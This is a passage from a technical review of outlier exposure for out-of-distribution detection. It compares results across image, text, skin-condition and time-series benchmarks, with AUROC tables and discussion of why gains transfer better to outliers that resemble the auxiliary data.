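Outlier exposure clearly failed in one experiment from the same 2018 paper, in which Hendrycks and colleagues used in-distribution images with added noise as auxiliary outliers. The classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before. This agrees with the experiment by Hein and colleagues, whose noise-trained classifier stayed just as confident on most unfamiliar photographs.

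More sophisticated artificial outliers helped a little. An earlier method trains a second network to generate images near the boundaries between the known classes, and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. Training on these images raised the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, and fine-tuning the same classifier with real photographs then raised it to 97.2%. For CIFAR-100, the average rose from 67.2% to 69.3% with the generated images, and then to 77.9% after fine-tuning with real photographs.

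In all these cases, the loss trained the model toward much the same goal, low confidence on the outliers, so the large differences in transfer came mainly from the choice of outliers.

### The argument for transfer, premise by premise

Hendrycks and colleagues describe OE as teaching a network cues for whether an input is unfamiliar. Spelled out, the argument that these cues will work on a new kind of outlier has three premises:

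1. The auxiliary outliers share some cues with unseen outliers, and ID data lack those cues.
2. Training makes the network respond to the shared cues, rather than to whatever identifies the auxiliary collection.
3. The particular kind of outlier that the classifier later meets has the cues that the network learned.

If all three hold, the network should be less confident about the new outliers, even though it has never seen anything like them.

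The house-number experiment is the best evidence that shared cues exist. Photographs, icons and letters have little in common except that none is a house number, yet training on photographs mostly carried over to icons and letters. The shared cue need not be one a person would notice, and could be as simple as the absence of digit-like strokes in the middle of the picture.

The noise experiment shows that a network can learn to recognize only its auxiliary data. Noise is easy to recognize, so the network could satisfy the loss without learning anything else about unfamiliar images. No single pattern identifies all the outliers in a large and varied collection of photographs, so the network has to rely on something broader. A result on text supports this. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, the film-review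 classifier's average AUROC went from 89.3% to 90.1%. If the gain from outlier exposure had come from some peculiarity of Wikipedia, the replacement should have made more difference.

The third premise is the hardest to support because it concerns inputs that nobody has collected yet. Each new test set can confirm it for only one more kind of outlier. It held for blobs and icons, but apparently failed for the Tiny ImageNet classifier on two-valued noise, even though the same training succeeded on photographs.

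One could try to avoid the third premise. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that OE gives a network "a more conservative concept of the inliers", meaning that it accepts a narrower range of inputs as members of its known classes. A network that had fully learned this concept would reject any input outside those classes, whether or not it resembled the auxiliary outliers. The results on noise count against this full version. A partial version could still be true, but we can't tell from scores alone whether a network rejected an icon because it resembled the auxiliary outliers or because it didn't look enough like a house number.

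### Size, diversity and closeness of the auxiliary data

The auxiliary dataset does not need to be very large. Hendrycks and colleagues often used only about 1% of Tiny Images because fine-tuning was short, and they found 50,000 images worked almost as well.

The diversity of the auxiliary data mattered more than its size. A CIFAR-10 classifier exposed to ten CIFAR-100 classes had an average AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve) of 78.5%. The average was 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes after that barely helped. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common outliers are, and these tests had one outlier for every five ID images. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so using more classes may also have meant using more images, and the comparison does not cleanly separate diversity from size.

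A comparison between two auxiliary datasets of the same size is more convincing. Using the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which cover only ten classes, as outliers hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier's detection, whereas using 50,000 varied images from Tiny Images improved it greatly.

The emoji result shows that auxiliary outliers need not be close to the test outliers for OE to help. Closeness to the ID data is useful because it makes the training task harder to solve with a superficial cue, as with the preprocessed text mentioned earlier, but too much closeness can hurt. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the auxiliary outliers that were difficult for the network, detection improved on the hardest test outliers but became slightly worse on noise, so learning to reject difficult cases does not necessarily teach a network to reject easy ones.

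### How few outliers can be enough

Even a very small number of outliers can help a great deal in anomaly detection, a simpler task in which a network learns what is normal without sorting the normal images into classes. Liznerski and colleagues treated each of 30 ImageNet classes in turn as normal and tested whether a network could detect images from the other 29. They took the auxiliary outliers from ImageNet-22K.

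An ordinary two-class classifier, trained to separate the normal class from the full collection of auxiliary outliers, reached an average AUROC of 97.7%. The best earlier method, which used no outliers, had reached 91.6%. The classifier beat that score with only about 256 randomly chosen outliers. Those images were far too few to represent everything that might count as abnormal, so the network must have learned something that applied well beyond them.

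Even a single well-chosen outlier image could help. For the first ten of the 30 classes, Liznerski and colleagues searched for the one that gave the best result. They used a method that pulls normal images towards one point in the network's feature space and pushes outliers away from it. The average AUROC was 79.3% with the best image and 39.2% with the worst, which is worse than chance. The best image worked about as well as 32 random ones. However, they selected images using test scores, so 79.3% is what is possible rather than what someone could expect in practice. The worst images often had colours similar to those of the normal class.

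Three further results limit how far this extends:

- **Varied normal data.** When Liznerski and colleagues treated all classes but one as normal, the networks needed more outliers to do well. This is closer to the usual OOD setting, in which a classifier has many known classes.
- **Subtle defects.** On photographs of manufactured items, such as intact and damaged screws, adding more natural images made almost no difference. The two methods scored about 66% and 70% with the full collection, while a method based on pretrained features scored about 99%.
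- **Strong pretraining.** CLIP reached 99.88% on the 30 ImageNet classes with no outliers and no further training. Fine-tuning it with outliers raised this to 99.90%.

The third premise clearly fails for the screws. A photograph of a cat differs from one of an intact screw in many ways, but few of those differences also distinguish a damaged screw from an intact one.

### Image results from 2025 and 2026

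More recent work uses auxiliary data with less overlap and compares OE with stronger alternatives. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, tested a range of methods on OpenOOD v1.5, including their own, AOE. OE trains the network to make uniform predictions on auxiliary outliers, which ignores that a school bus looks more like a truck than a cat. AOE instead trains the network towards a softened version of its own prediction, and learns how much to soften it.

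The table shows the average AUROC on far-OOD test sets. T2FNorm normalizes the network's features during training and uses no outliers.

| Known classes | MSP | OE | AOE | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 90.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 93.4% |

OE improves far-OOD detection over plain MSP on both CIFAR datasets, though by less than it improves near-OOD detection in the same benchmark. For the ImageNet classifier, it makes far-OOD detection slightly worse. T2FNorm beats ordinary OE in all three rows, so auxiliary outliers are not necessary for good far-OOD detection, at least on these tests. AOE is clearly ahead of T2FNorm only on CIFAR-100, and the two are practically level on CIFAR-10.

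AUROC also varies widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the AUROC after OE was 99.6% on house numbers and 90.2% on handwritten digits. Both sets show digits, but the house numbers are colour photographs, like the auxiliary outliers, while the handwritten digits are plain strokes on a blank background. DAL, a variant of OE that alters the auxiliary outliers to make them harder, had a wider gap, with 99.1% on house numbers and 75.4% on handwritten digits.

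Shen and colleagues report better results for CIFAR-10. The average AUROC was 90.6% for MSP, 97.5% for OE and 98.7% for RecOE. OE had perfect scores on two of the five test sets, but RecOE also did well on Places365, a harder one. It failed to flag 8.3% of the scenes there, compared with 44.9% for OE.

On the full ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis++ had the best far-OOD result in their comparison, with an AUROC of 94.8%. RecOE reached 93.6%, and two other recent OE methods reached between 85% and 88%. Mahalanobis++, a 2025 detector, measures how far an input's normalized features lie from those of the known classes. It uses no outliers and does not retrain the classifier. The comparison is not entirely even, because Mahalanobis++ ran on a classifier with 68.7% accuracy, while the classifiers trained with outliers had about 76%.

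The far-OOD average combines just two test sets, on which RecOE and Mahalanobis++ had opposite strengths:

| Share of outliers let through | RecOE | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 7.9% | 50.2% |
| Textures | 55.1% | 5.7% |

RecOE's training on ImageNet-21K, which includes many plants, transferred well to the iNaturalist images but poorly to close-up textures, although the benchmark counts both as far from the known classes. The detector trained without outliers would be a much better choice where textures are expected.

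### Text results from 2026

Recent evidence on text is scarcer and concerns a somewhat different method. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for a model that summarizes BBC news articles. The summarizer has no list of classes over which to spread its confidence, so the usual OE loss does not apply. The detector instead uses the summarizer's internal representation of each word or word fragment, and leaves the summarizer unchanged. It learns to place news articles from the training set close to a reference point and auxiliary texts far from it.

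Hofmann and colleagues drew auxiliary texts from C4, a broad collection of web pages, and varied the number of texts from zero to 10,000. Detection improved as the number grew. The test outliers came from other news publishers, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. Because C4 is so broad, it may include text similar to some of these, so the improvement is only modest evidence of transfer to unseen kinds of novelty.

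The paper's headline result compares detectors trained on ID texts alone. With 95% of ID texts accepted, the paper's detector let through 4.67% of outliers, compared with 27.84% for the best earlier method. Its AUROC in this setting was 99.9% on Reddit posts and 99.8% on chat dialogues, the inputs that differ most clearly from news, and 97.5% on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For this summarizer, auxiliary text could therefore add almost nothing on clearly different inputs, and most of the room for improvement was on other news.

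Hofmann and colleagues warn that the auxiliary data determines the detector's boundary, which may be in the wrong place if the outliers met in use differ from that data. They also point out that most plausible kinds of outlier remain untested, so it is unclear how well success on a few datasets predicts success in general.

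## New classes that closely resemble the known ones

A bird classifier in use is more likely to receive an image of a bird species missing from its training data than an image of a handwritten digit. New classes that closely resemble the known ones are often the most important to detect, but the evidence that OE helps with them is much more mixed than it is for clearly different inputs.

### Where the boundary has to pass

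Suppose a classifier is trained on two species of bird, one grey and one yellow, with street scenes as its auxiliary outliers. Suppose also that the network scores each picture from 0 to 10 on how much it looks like a bird and on how yellow it is.

| Picture | Bird-likeness | Yellowness |
|---|---|---|
| Grey species (known) | 9 | 2 |
| Yellow species (known) | 9 | 8 |
| Street scenes (auxiliary outliers) | 1 | 0 to 10 |
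| New olive species | 9 | 5 |
| New pale grey species | 9 | 1 |

The network can reach a low OE loss by giving uniform predictions whenever bird-likeness is below 5. A cutoff of 3 or 7 would work equally well, because the training data contain nothing between 1 and 9. A handwritten digit probably scores low too, so the same cutoff would catch it. But no cutoff on bird-likeness can catch the new species, which score exactly as high as the known ones. To catch them, the network would need a boundary around each known species that separates it from other birds. The OE loss doesn't penalize the network for lacking these boundaries, because none of the auxiliary outliers are birds.

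The olive bird may get a low MSP even without OE, because it lies halfway between the two known species and the classifier has to switch from one answer to the other somewhere in between. This doesn't help with the pale grey bird, which lies on the far side of the grey species. The classifier will probably call it grey with high confidence, before and after OE.

Adding more street scenes would not change this. A broad collection of web images might include some unfamiliar birds, but a careful experimenter removes them to keep the test outliers unseen, which also removes the images most likely to resemble the new species. If two species look the same in photographs, no detector can separate them, whatever auxiliary data it is trained on. This is why theorems about detection often need assumptions about how separated the classes are.

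### Held-out aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds

Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, tested new classes that closely resemble the known ones, using four datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and North American birds, each divided into many narrow classes. They trained a classifier on most of the classes in a dataset and held out the rest as near-OOD inputs. The bird dataset had 200 known classes and 55 new ones. They repeated each test with three random choices of held-out classes, and used images from the other three datasets as clearly different outliers.

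If a classifier has a class for cats, it isn't obvious whether it should flag a leopard as new or call it a cat. Narrow classes avoid this ambiguity, since a classifier of bird species should clearly flag a new species.

The auxiliary outliers came from WebVision, a collection of images found by searching Flickr and Google for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Zhang and colleagues removed 491,000 images related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, which left about 1.9 million. The table shows the percentage of outliers detected when 95% of ID images are accepted, averaged over the three splits. "Mixed" is the paper's method, described below.

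| Known classes | New classes: MSP | New classes: OE | New classes: mixed | Other datasets: MSP | Other datasets: OE | Other datasets: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 21.4 | 20.1 | 29.5 | 71.2 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Cars | 56.1 | 52.5 | 68.9 | 87.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Butterflies | 32.8 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 88.5 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Birds | 22.4 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 68.7 | 98.0 | 91.9 |

Outlier exposure made detection of the other datasets almost perfect for three of the four classifiers, even though its auxiliary data contained nothing like them. On new classes of the same kind, it did slightly worse on average than maximum softmax probability alone. The losses were small, and outlier exposure was marginally ahead in three of the twelve splits, so it is probably fairer to say that it had no effect than that it did harm. The bird classifier still missed nearly four in five pictures of new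 birds.

A variant of OE that trains on the outliers in the same collection that the network finds most difficult caught even fewer of the new aircraft, cars and birds. Even the street scenes that look most like birds are presumably very different from a new bird species.

Zhang and colleagues mapped the features of an ordinary bird classifier in two dimensions to see why OE worked on one kind of outlier and not the other. The auxiliary outliers surrounded the region where the aircraft, cars and butterflies lay. The new birds were spread over a much wider area, and many lay inside or very close to the clusters of known species. The map agrees with the detection scores, although a two-dimensional map of a space with many dimensions can mislead.

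A second possible explanation, which the experiment can't rule out, is that the network partly learned to recognize an image's source. The new birds came from the same dataset as the known ones, while the auxiliary images and the clearly different outliers all came from elsewhere.

### Mixing known images with outliers

Zhang and colleagues tried to fill the gap around the known classes by combining each auxiliary outlier with an ID image. If m is the share of the ID image in the mixture, then

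mixed image = m × (ID image) + (1 − m) × (auxiliary outlier)

training target = m × (correct class) + (1 − m) × U

where U is again the uniform distribution over the known classes. Suppose the classifier knows 200 species and an image is 70% bird and 30% street scene. The target gives the correct species a probability of about 0.70 and each of the others 0.0015. Training draws a new value of m at random for each step, so the classifier learns to lose confidence gradually as the bird fades out. With m fixed at 0, the method becomes ordinary OE.

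A second version, the one in the table, pastes a patch from one picture into the other instead of blending the two. It detected 4 to 13 percentage points more of the new classes than MSP. It also raised ordinary classification accuracy by 1.1 points on average, whereas OE lowered it by 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the mixtures served as extra training examples, since these datasets often have only tens of images per class.

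The outliers account for only part of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues mixed ID images only with one another, detection of new classes still improved, though by less, and detection of the other datasets rarely improved. Adding ordinary OE to that training reduced accuracy by up to 10%, because the two objectives gave conflicting targets to similar images.

Even with mixing, the classifier missed 73% of pictures of new bird classes. Mixing also did worse than plain OE when Wan and colleagues compared the methods on a broader benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, in 2026. Its near-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 88.7%, against 94.8% for plain OE, and it was also behind on CIFAR-100 and 200 ImageNet classes. The known classes in this benchmark are mostly broader, and the auxiliary data may already contain images close to the test outliers, in which case mixing ID images into them would have little benefit.

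### Outliers generated beside the known classes

Another way to fill the gap is to generate images for it. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained an image generator to produce pictures that look like the training images but belong to none of the known classes. Its training objective favoured visual similarity to the ID images, and also disagreement among several classifiers that had all learned the same classes. They measured disagreement as

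H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is the entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest for a uniform one. Suppose one classifier is certain that an image shows a fox and another is certain that it shows a wolf. The average prediction is 50% for each, with an entropy of 0.69, while each separate prediction has an entropy of zero, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both classifiers say 50% fox and 50% wolf, the disagreement is zero, even though both are unsure. The measure therefore favours images that similar classifiers interpret differently over images that all of them find ambiguous.

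Mukhoti and colleagues describe the resulting images for ImageNet as patches of the original classes in an odd order, which look similar to real images but are unrecognizable as a whole. Images made this way don't depict new objects in the ordinary sense.

They then used OE to train CIFAR-100 classifiers with either photographs of house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 images, or generated images as the auxiliary data. The main test was on Tiny ImageNet, which they had not used in training. The table gives AUROC, and its last two columns are for the ResNet-50 network only.

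| Auxiliary outliers | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Tiny ImageNet, Wide ResNet | House numbers | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.52% | 81.84% | 80.97% | 56.38% |
| House numbers | 80.02% | 82.77% | – | 60.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.11% | 82.98% | 82.97% | 62.60% |
| Generated images | 84.40% | 85.63% | 87.02% | – |

On Tiny ImageNet, house numbers helped least, CIFAR-10 images helped more, and generated images helped most for both networks. The paper doesn't report variation across repeated runs, and house numbers and CIFAR-10 were only 0.2 points apart for the Wide ResNet, so CIFAR-10's advantage there is uncertain. The generated images' lead is clearer, at 1.3 points for one network and 2.7 for the other.

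The other two columns suggest that transfer works better in one direction than the other. Training on generated images, which look like CIFAR-100, improved detection of house numbers by about six points. Training on house numbers improved detection of generated images by only about four, leaving it not far above chance. In the bird example, a tight boundary around each known species would also exclude street scenes, but a model could exclude street scenes with a boundary far from any of the species. The pattern doesn't always hold. Hendrycks and colleagues found that emphasizing difficult outliers made detection of noise slightly worse.

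This experiment is encouraging for OE, although even the best auxiliary collection raised the AUROC by only four or five points. It is also a milder test than the one on birds, because many Tiny ImageNet classes do not closely resemble any CIFAR-100 class.

### Better results in open-set recognition

Some of the best results for OE on new classes come from open-set recognition, a related field in which a classifier must label inputs from known classes and detect inputs from unknown ones. *OpenOOD* (2022) describes the usual test, which splits the classes of one dataset into known and unknown groups. A model might train on six CIFAR-10 classes and then have to detect the other four. Because all ten classes come from the same source, the model can't rely on differences in style to detect the unknown ones.

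Wang and colleagues compared OE with ordinary training and with ARPL+CS, a method developed for open-set recognition. For OE, they used their filtered set of 300,000 Tiny Images. These are the AUROCs of the MSP detector, averaged over five runs.

| Known classes | New classes | Ordinary training | ARPL+CS | OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six from CIFAR-10 | The other four | 91.78% | 92.53% | 96.29% |
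| Four from CIFAR-10 | Ten from CIFAR-100 | 93.81% | 95.71% | 99.29% |
| Four from CIFAR-10 | Fifty from CIFAR-100 | 90.20% | 94.03% | 98.70% |
| Twenty from Tiny ImageNet | The other 180 | 79.82% | 82.80% | 78.67% |

OE was clearly the best method on the first three tests. On six ordinary OOD test sets, it raised the average AUROC from 93.41% to 98.57%, close to the maximum. The CIFAR results are good evidence that OE can help with new classes whose images come from the same source as the known ones. They are weaker evidence about new classes that closely resemble the known ones. In a CIFAR-10 split, cats may be known and dogs new, but a network trained on frogs may also have to detect aeroplanes.

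OE made detection slightly worse on Tiny ImageNet, perhaps partly because the known and unknown classes share a source. Unlike the CIFAR images, Tiny ImageNet pictures come from a different collection than the auxiliary outliers, so the network could have learned to recognize the source instead of the content. It would then group the unknown classes with the known ones, as in the bird example. This is only one possible explanation, because the Tiny ImageNet test is also harder in general, with many more unknown classes.

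Wang and colleagues also looked at how strongly each part of the network responded to different images. With four CIFAR-10 classes known, the early layers responded to the other six much as they did to the known ones, and differences appeared only in later layers. House numbers produced very different responses even in the early layers. Early layers mostly register edges and textures, so these results fit the idea that detecting a near class depends on features of its content. The later layers separated familiar from unfamiliar images better after OE than after ordinary training.

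### The same comparison at larger scale

The advantage mostly disappeared when Wang and colleagues moved to larger images and narrower classes. They used a ResNet-50 network and datasets that divide the new classes into an easy group and a hard group, which is more similar to the known classes. They tried scene photographs from Places and web images from YFCC-15M as auxiliary data. The detector's score was the largest logit, and each cell gives the AUROC for the easy group, then the hard group.

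| Known classes | Ordinary training | OE with Places | OE with YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 80.28% / 75.05% | 82.42% / 75.58% | 79.37% / 72.55% |
| Birds | 88.29% / 79.33% | 79.16% / 73.83% | 75.19% / 70.28% |
| Cars | 94.03% / 82.24% | 91.02% / 78.69% | 84.03% / 71.34% |
| Aircraft | 90.65% / 82.55% | 88.38% / 79.19% | 74.20% / 66.63% |

OE with scene images improved detection slightly on ImageNet-1K, but this result is the least reliable because the audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects from known classes in about half of the easy images and two-fifths of the hard ones. OE made detection worse on birds, cars and aircraft with either auxiliary collection. On aircraft, OE with YFCC-15M lowered the detection score by about 16 points in both the easy and hard groups.

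These losses are much larger than those Zhang and colleagues found on similar datasets. The two papers used different measures and training procedures, but filtering may also explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues removed pictures of birds, cars and aircraft from their auxiliary data. YFCC-15M almost certainly contains many such pictures, and without similar filtering, OE would train a bird classifier to be unsure about birds.

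Wang and colleagues put more weight on the distance between the auxiliary and test outliers. In the journal version of their paper, they attribute OE's strong results on existing benchmarks largely to overlap between the two sets in feature space. Either account could explain why a method that looked almost perfect on small images did so badly here.

OE looked somewhat better in a more recent test. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, Wan and colleagues reported a near-OOD AUROC of 84.5% with OE and 83.3% with plain MSP. The gain was small even though the auxiliary data, the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes, resembled the known classes more closely than photographs of scenes do.

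### A practical test on rare skin conditions

In medicine, close outliers are sometimes available for training. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used 14,427 cases from clinics in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs. The 26 most common conditions were the known classes. Another 199 conditions, each with fewer than 100 cases and some with only one, were the outliers the classifier had to flag.

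Roy and colleagues used different rare conditions for training (68), validation (66) and testing (65), and kept each patient in a single set. This gives a fairly clean test of generalization to unseen classes. The auxiliary outliers are skin conditions from the same clinics, so they resemble the known classes and differ little from them in style, which removes two of the difficulties in the bird experiment.

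| Use of rare conditions in training | AUROC on new rare conditions | Accuracy on known conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None (MSP) | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| OE | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| One extra class for all of them | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| A separate extra class for each | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| Separate classes plus a hierarchical loss | 79.4% | 74.0% |

OE improved the AUROC by less than a point, so having outliers near the known classes was not enough to improve detection much. The training set contained only 1,111 cases of rare conditions, which may be too few to cover the ways a new condition can differ from 26 common ones. But the same cases were more useful under other training objectives. Even grouping them into a single extra class worked better than OE, the reverse of what Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2018.

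The most successful approach used a separate label for each rare condition. The network had 26 outputs for the known conditions and 68 for the rare ones, and its outlier score was the total probability of the 68. If the network assigns a new condition probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for three rare classes and zero for the other rare classes, the outlier score is 0.6, even though the condition doesn't match any of them well. The hierarchical loss adds a term that rewards assigning more total probability to the correct group, known or rare.

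Most of the gain came from giving each condition its own class. The hierarchical term added only roughly one point, about as much as results varied between training runs, and it needed careful tuning. With ten times as much weight on that term, the AUROC fell to 71.3% and accuracy on the known conditions fell to 50.5%.

Roy and colleagues suggest that a single class for every rare condition is hard to learn because the conditions have so little in common, and that separate classes lead to richer features. OE has a related disadvantage because it trains the network to give the same uniform prediction for all 68 conditions, which does not directly train it to tell them apart. Separate classes require labels, however, and large collections of web images usually have only rough labels or none.

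The test may also be stricter than clinical use. A clinic would probably see some of the rare conditions in the training data, and Roy and colleagues note that detection could then be better than these scores suggest.

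## How far the gain depends on resemblance to the auxiliary outliers

In the bird experiment, the new birds were close to the known species and also unlike anything in the auxiliary data, which contained no birds. Either fact could explain OE's poor results. The experiment fits the common summary that OE works well on outliers far from the known classes and poorly on outliers close to them, but that summary leaves out how much the test outliers resemble the auxiliary ones. To tell the two explanations apart, we need outliers close to the known classes that resemble the auxiliary data, or outliers far from the known classes that don't.

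### Gains on near and far outliers in OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 includes test outliers that resemble the auxiliary data and others that don't. For the CIFAR classifiers, the auxiliary images come from the same parent collection as one of the near test sets, while the far test sets include handwritten digits and textures. The auxiliary and test outliers share no class labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a small standard network, ResNet-18, three times with each method and averaged the AUROC.

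| Known classes | Test outliers | MSP | OE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 94.8% | +6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.0% | +5.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 88.3% | +8.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 81.4% | +3.6 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 83.3% | 84.8% | +1.5 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 90.1% | 89.0% | −1.1 |

OE helped more with near outliers than with far ones for all three classifiers, contrary to the common summary. After OE, far outliers were still easier to detect for two of the classifiers. For CIFAR-100, near outliers were easier to detect, as they already were with plain MSP.

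Comparing gains in AUROC points can mislead, because a detector that starts at 90% has less room to improve than one that starts at 80%. Subtracting the AUROC from 100% gives the share of pairs of one outlier and one ID image that the detector ranks wrongly. For CIFAR-10, OE cut that share from 12.0% to 5.2% on near outliers and from 9.3% to 4.0% on far ones, a reduction of about 57% in both groups, so the benefit wasn't really larger on near outliers. For CIFAR-100, the reduction was 41% on near outliers and 16% on far ones. For the ImageNet classifier, the share fell by 9% on near outliers and rose by 11% on far ones.

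ImageNet's drop on far outliers is small but several times larger than the variation between training runs, so it is probably real. CIFAR-100's score on far outliers varied much more between runs (standard deviation 1.5 points), so that gain is less certain.

### Checking the explanation against individual test sets

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on outliers helps mainly when the test outliers are similar to the training ones. Their example is the CIFAR-100 classifier, whose auxiliary set, TIN-597, resembles the near test set Tiny ImageNet. On far outliers, OE did worse than several methods that use no outliers. For CIFAR-100, one of these methods had a far AUROC of 82.4%. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest training images in the feature space of an ordinary classifier. For the ImageNet classifier, ASH, which removes many of the network's internal activations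 at test time and adjusts the rest, reached 93.9%, almost five points above OE.

The near score for CIFAR-100 is the average of the scores on two test sets, Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so a gain of 8 points means that the two scores rose by 16 points in total. In the 2018 experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, OE barely changed a CIFAR-100 classifier's score on CIFAR-10. If the same happened here, nearly all of the 16 points came from Tiny ImageNet. This is an inference, since the 2018 classifier used different auxiliary outliers, but it fits the explanation well.

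The evidence for CIFAR-10 is more direct. Li and colleagues used the same kind of network, the same auxiliary set and nearly the same settings in the experiment mentioned earlier, where OE did not help with MNIST handwritten digits. They take this as a sign that OE is sensitive to the choice of outliers, because the features that separate one set of outliers from the ID data may not separate another.

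MNIST is one of the four far test sets for CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD, along with house numbers, textures and scenes. If OE also failed to help on MNIST there, the other three sets must have gained an average of about seven points to produce the overall average of 5.3. All three consist of colour photographs, like the auxiliary images. Wan and colleagues' scores on this benchmark show the same pattern, with house numbers much easier to detect after OE than handwritten digits.

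ImageNet has no category for digits, so both kinds were an unseen class. Only the handwritten digits also differed from the auxiliary data in overall appearance. Similarity in the type of image may therefore matter more than similarity in its subject.

Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, though. Three other methods in the benchmark trained on the same auxiliary images for CIFAR-100. Their near AUROCs were 77.1% (MCD), 78.0% (UDG) and 81.0% (the mixing method from the bird experiment), compared with 80.3% for plain MSP. If similar outliers were enough, all three should have gained substantially, but two scored lower than MSP. The ImageNet result is also hard to explain by resemblance. The auxiliary data were the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes, and one of the near test sets, SSB-hard, comes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, so the two should look fairly alike. OE still gained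 only 1.5 points on near outliers.

### An outlier class made of cups and skyscrapers

Li and colleagues also ran a much smaller experiment to examine individual classes. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and gave it a third output for outliers, trained on cups and skyscrapers. They then tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. Every image came from the same collection, so the network could not detect outliers by recognizing their source.

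The network caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice. To measure resemblance, Li and colleagues compared the class names using BERT, a language model that represents words as lists of numbers. They concluded that an outlier class works only when the training outliers are very similar to those at test time, a condition they consider unrealistic in many applications.

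The result is suggestive, but hamsters are less like the training outliers than bottles are, and they also look more like one of the known classes, porcupines. A class unlike all four training classes, such as clouds, would be a better test of resemblance. Comparing names is also a rough method, because CIFAR-100's mice are animals, but the word "mouse" is close to "keyboard" because it also means a computer device.

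This network's training outliers were also extremely narrow, coming from only two classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 classifier detected outliers considerably better after exposure to 30 classes than to ten. The network's result shows how an outlier class can fail when its training outliers have very little variety, but it is weaker evidence about large auxiliary collections.

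### Features that separate one kind of outlier from the known classes

A third experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why success on one kind of outlier may not carry over to another. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes, relative to how much the ID data vary in each direction.

Suppose a network computes 100 independent features, and each varies by about one unit among ID images. The squared distance of an ID image from the centre is then about 100, give or take 14. An outlier that differs by three units in a single feature has a squared distance of about 109, which hardly stands out. If the detector used only that feature, a typical ID image would score about 1 and the outlier about 10, so the outlier would be much easier to detect. But the detector could not detect an outlier that differed only in some other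 feature.

Li and colleagues found this trade-off in real networks. They took four classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K and selected the combinations of features that best separated the ID images from one set of outliers. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average. In one network, however, the 32 combinations chosen using ImageNet-OOD, a test set of new object classes, significantly worsened detection on textures and iNaturalist plants, neither of which was used to choose the features.

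These networks were not trained with OE, and the experiment only selected among features they already had. OE changes the features themselves, and with a varied auxiliary collection it may produce more widely useful ones. The experiment is better evidence for a limit on tuning a detector to one set of outliers than for a limit on OE in general.

Resemblance to the pretraining data can also matter. Li and colleagues compared 54 pretrained networks and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes, detected ImageNet-OOD much better than the others. The networks' accuracy on the known classes hardly differed, so better features for classifying those classes are unlikely to explain the gain.

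### Training on one group of sensors and testing on another

The benchmark by Lunardi and colleagues requires training outliers to be separate from test outliers. It uses 158 datasets of time series, meaning measurements recorded over time, from two public archives, UCR (recordings with one channel) and UEA (recordings with several). Each dataset in turn serves as the ID data, and all the others in its archive serve as outliers. Near outliers come from the same type of measurement as the ID data, and far outliers come from a different type. For a classifier of heart recordings, heart recordings from other datasets are near, while audio and motion data are far.

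A model tested on near outliers may train only on far ones, and vice versa. The test outliers therefore always come from a group the model has not trained on, which is stricter than requiring only that training and test outliers share no classes. The table gives the share of outliers that pass as ID when 95% of ID recordings do. HyperTF, the paper's own method, classifies recordings by the direction of their feature vectors and can also train to keep auxiliary outliers apart from ID data. All HyperTF rows use the Mahalanobis++ detector.

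| Method | UCR, near | UCR, far | UEA, near | UEA, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE with MSP | 72.59% | 69.23% | 76.06% | 69.25% |
| HyperTF, no outliers | 12.91% | 2.12% | 6.05% | 3.30% |
| HyperTF, with outliers | 12.56% | 1.90% | 4.94% | 4.21% |
| HyperTF, with outliers and mixing | 12.54% | 1.92% | 4.88% | 3.03% |

Ordinary OE did very badly on near outliers. Elsewhere in the paper, plain MSP missed 66.99% of near outliers on UCR and 62.54% on UEA, so training on far outliers seems to have made near detection worse by about 6 points on UCR and 14 on UEA. OE also started from a weak baseline, since MSP's near AUROC on these data was only about 55%.

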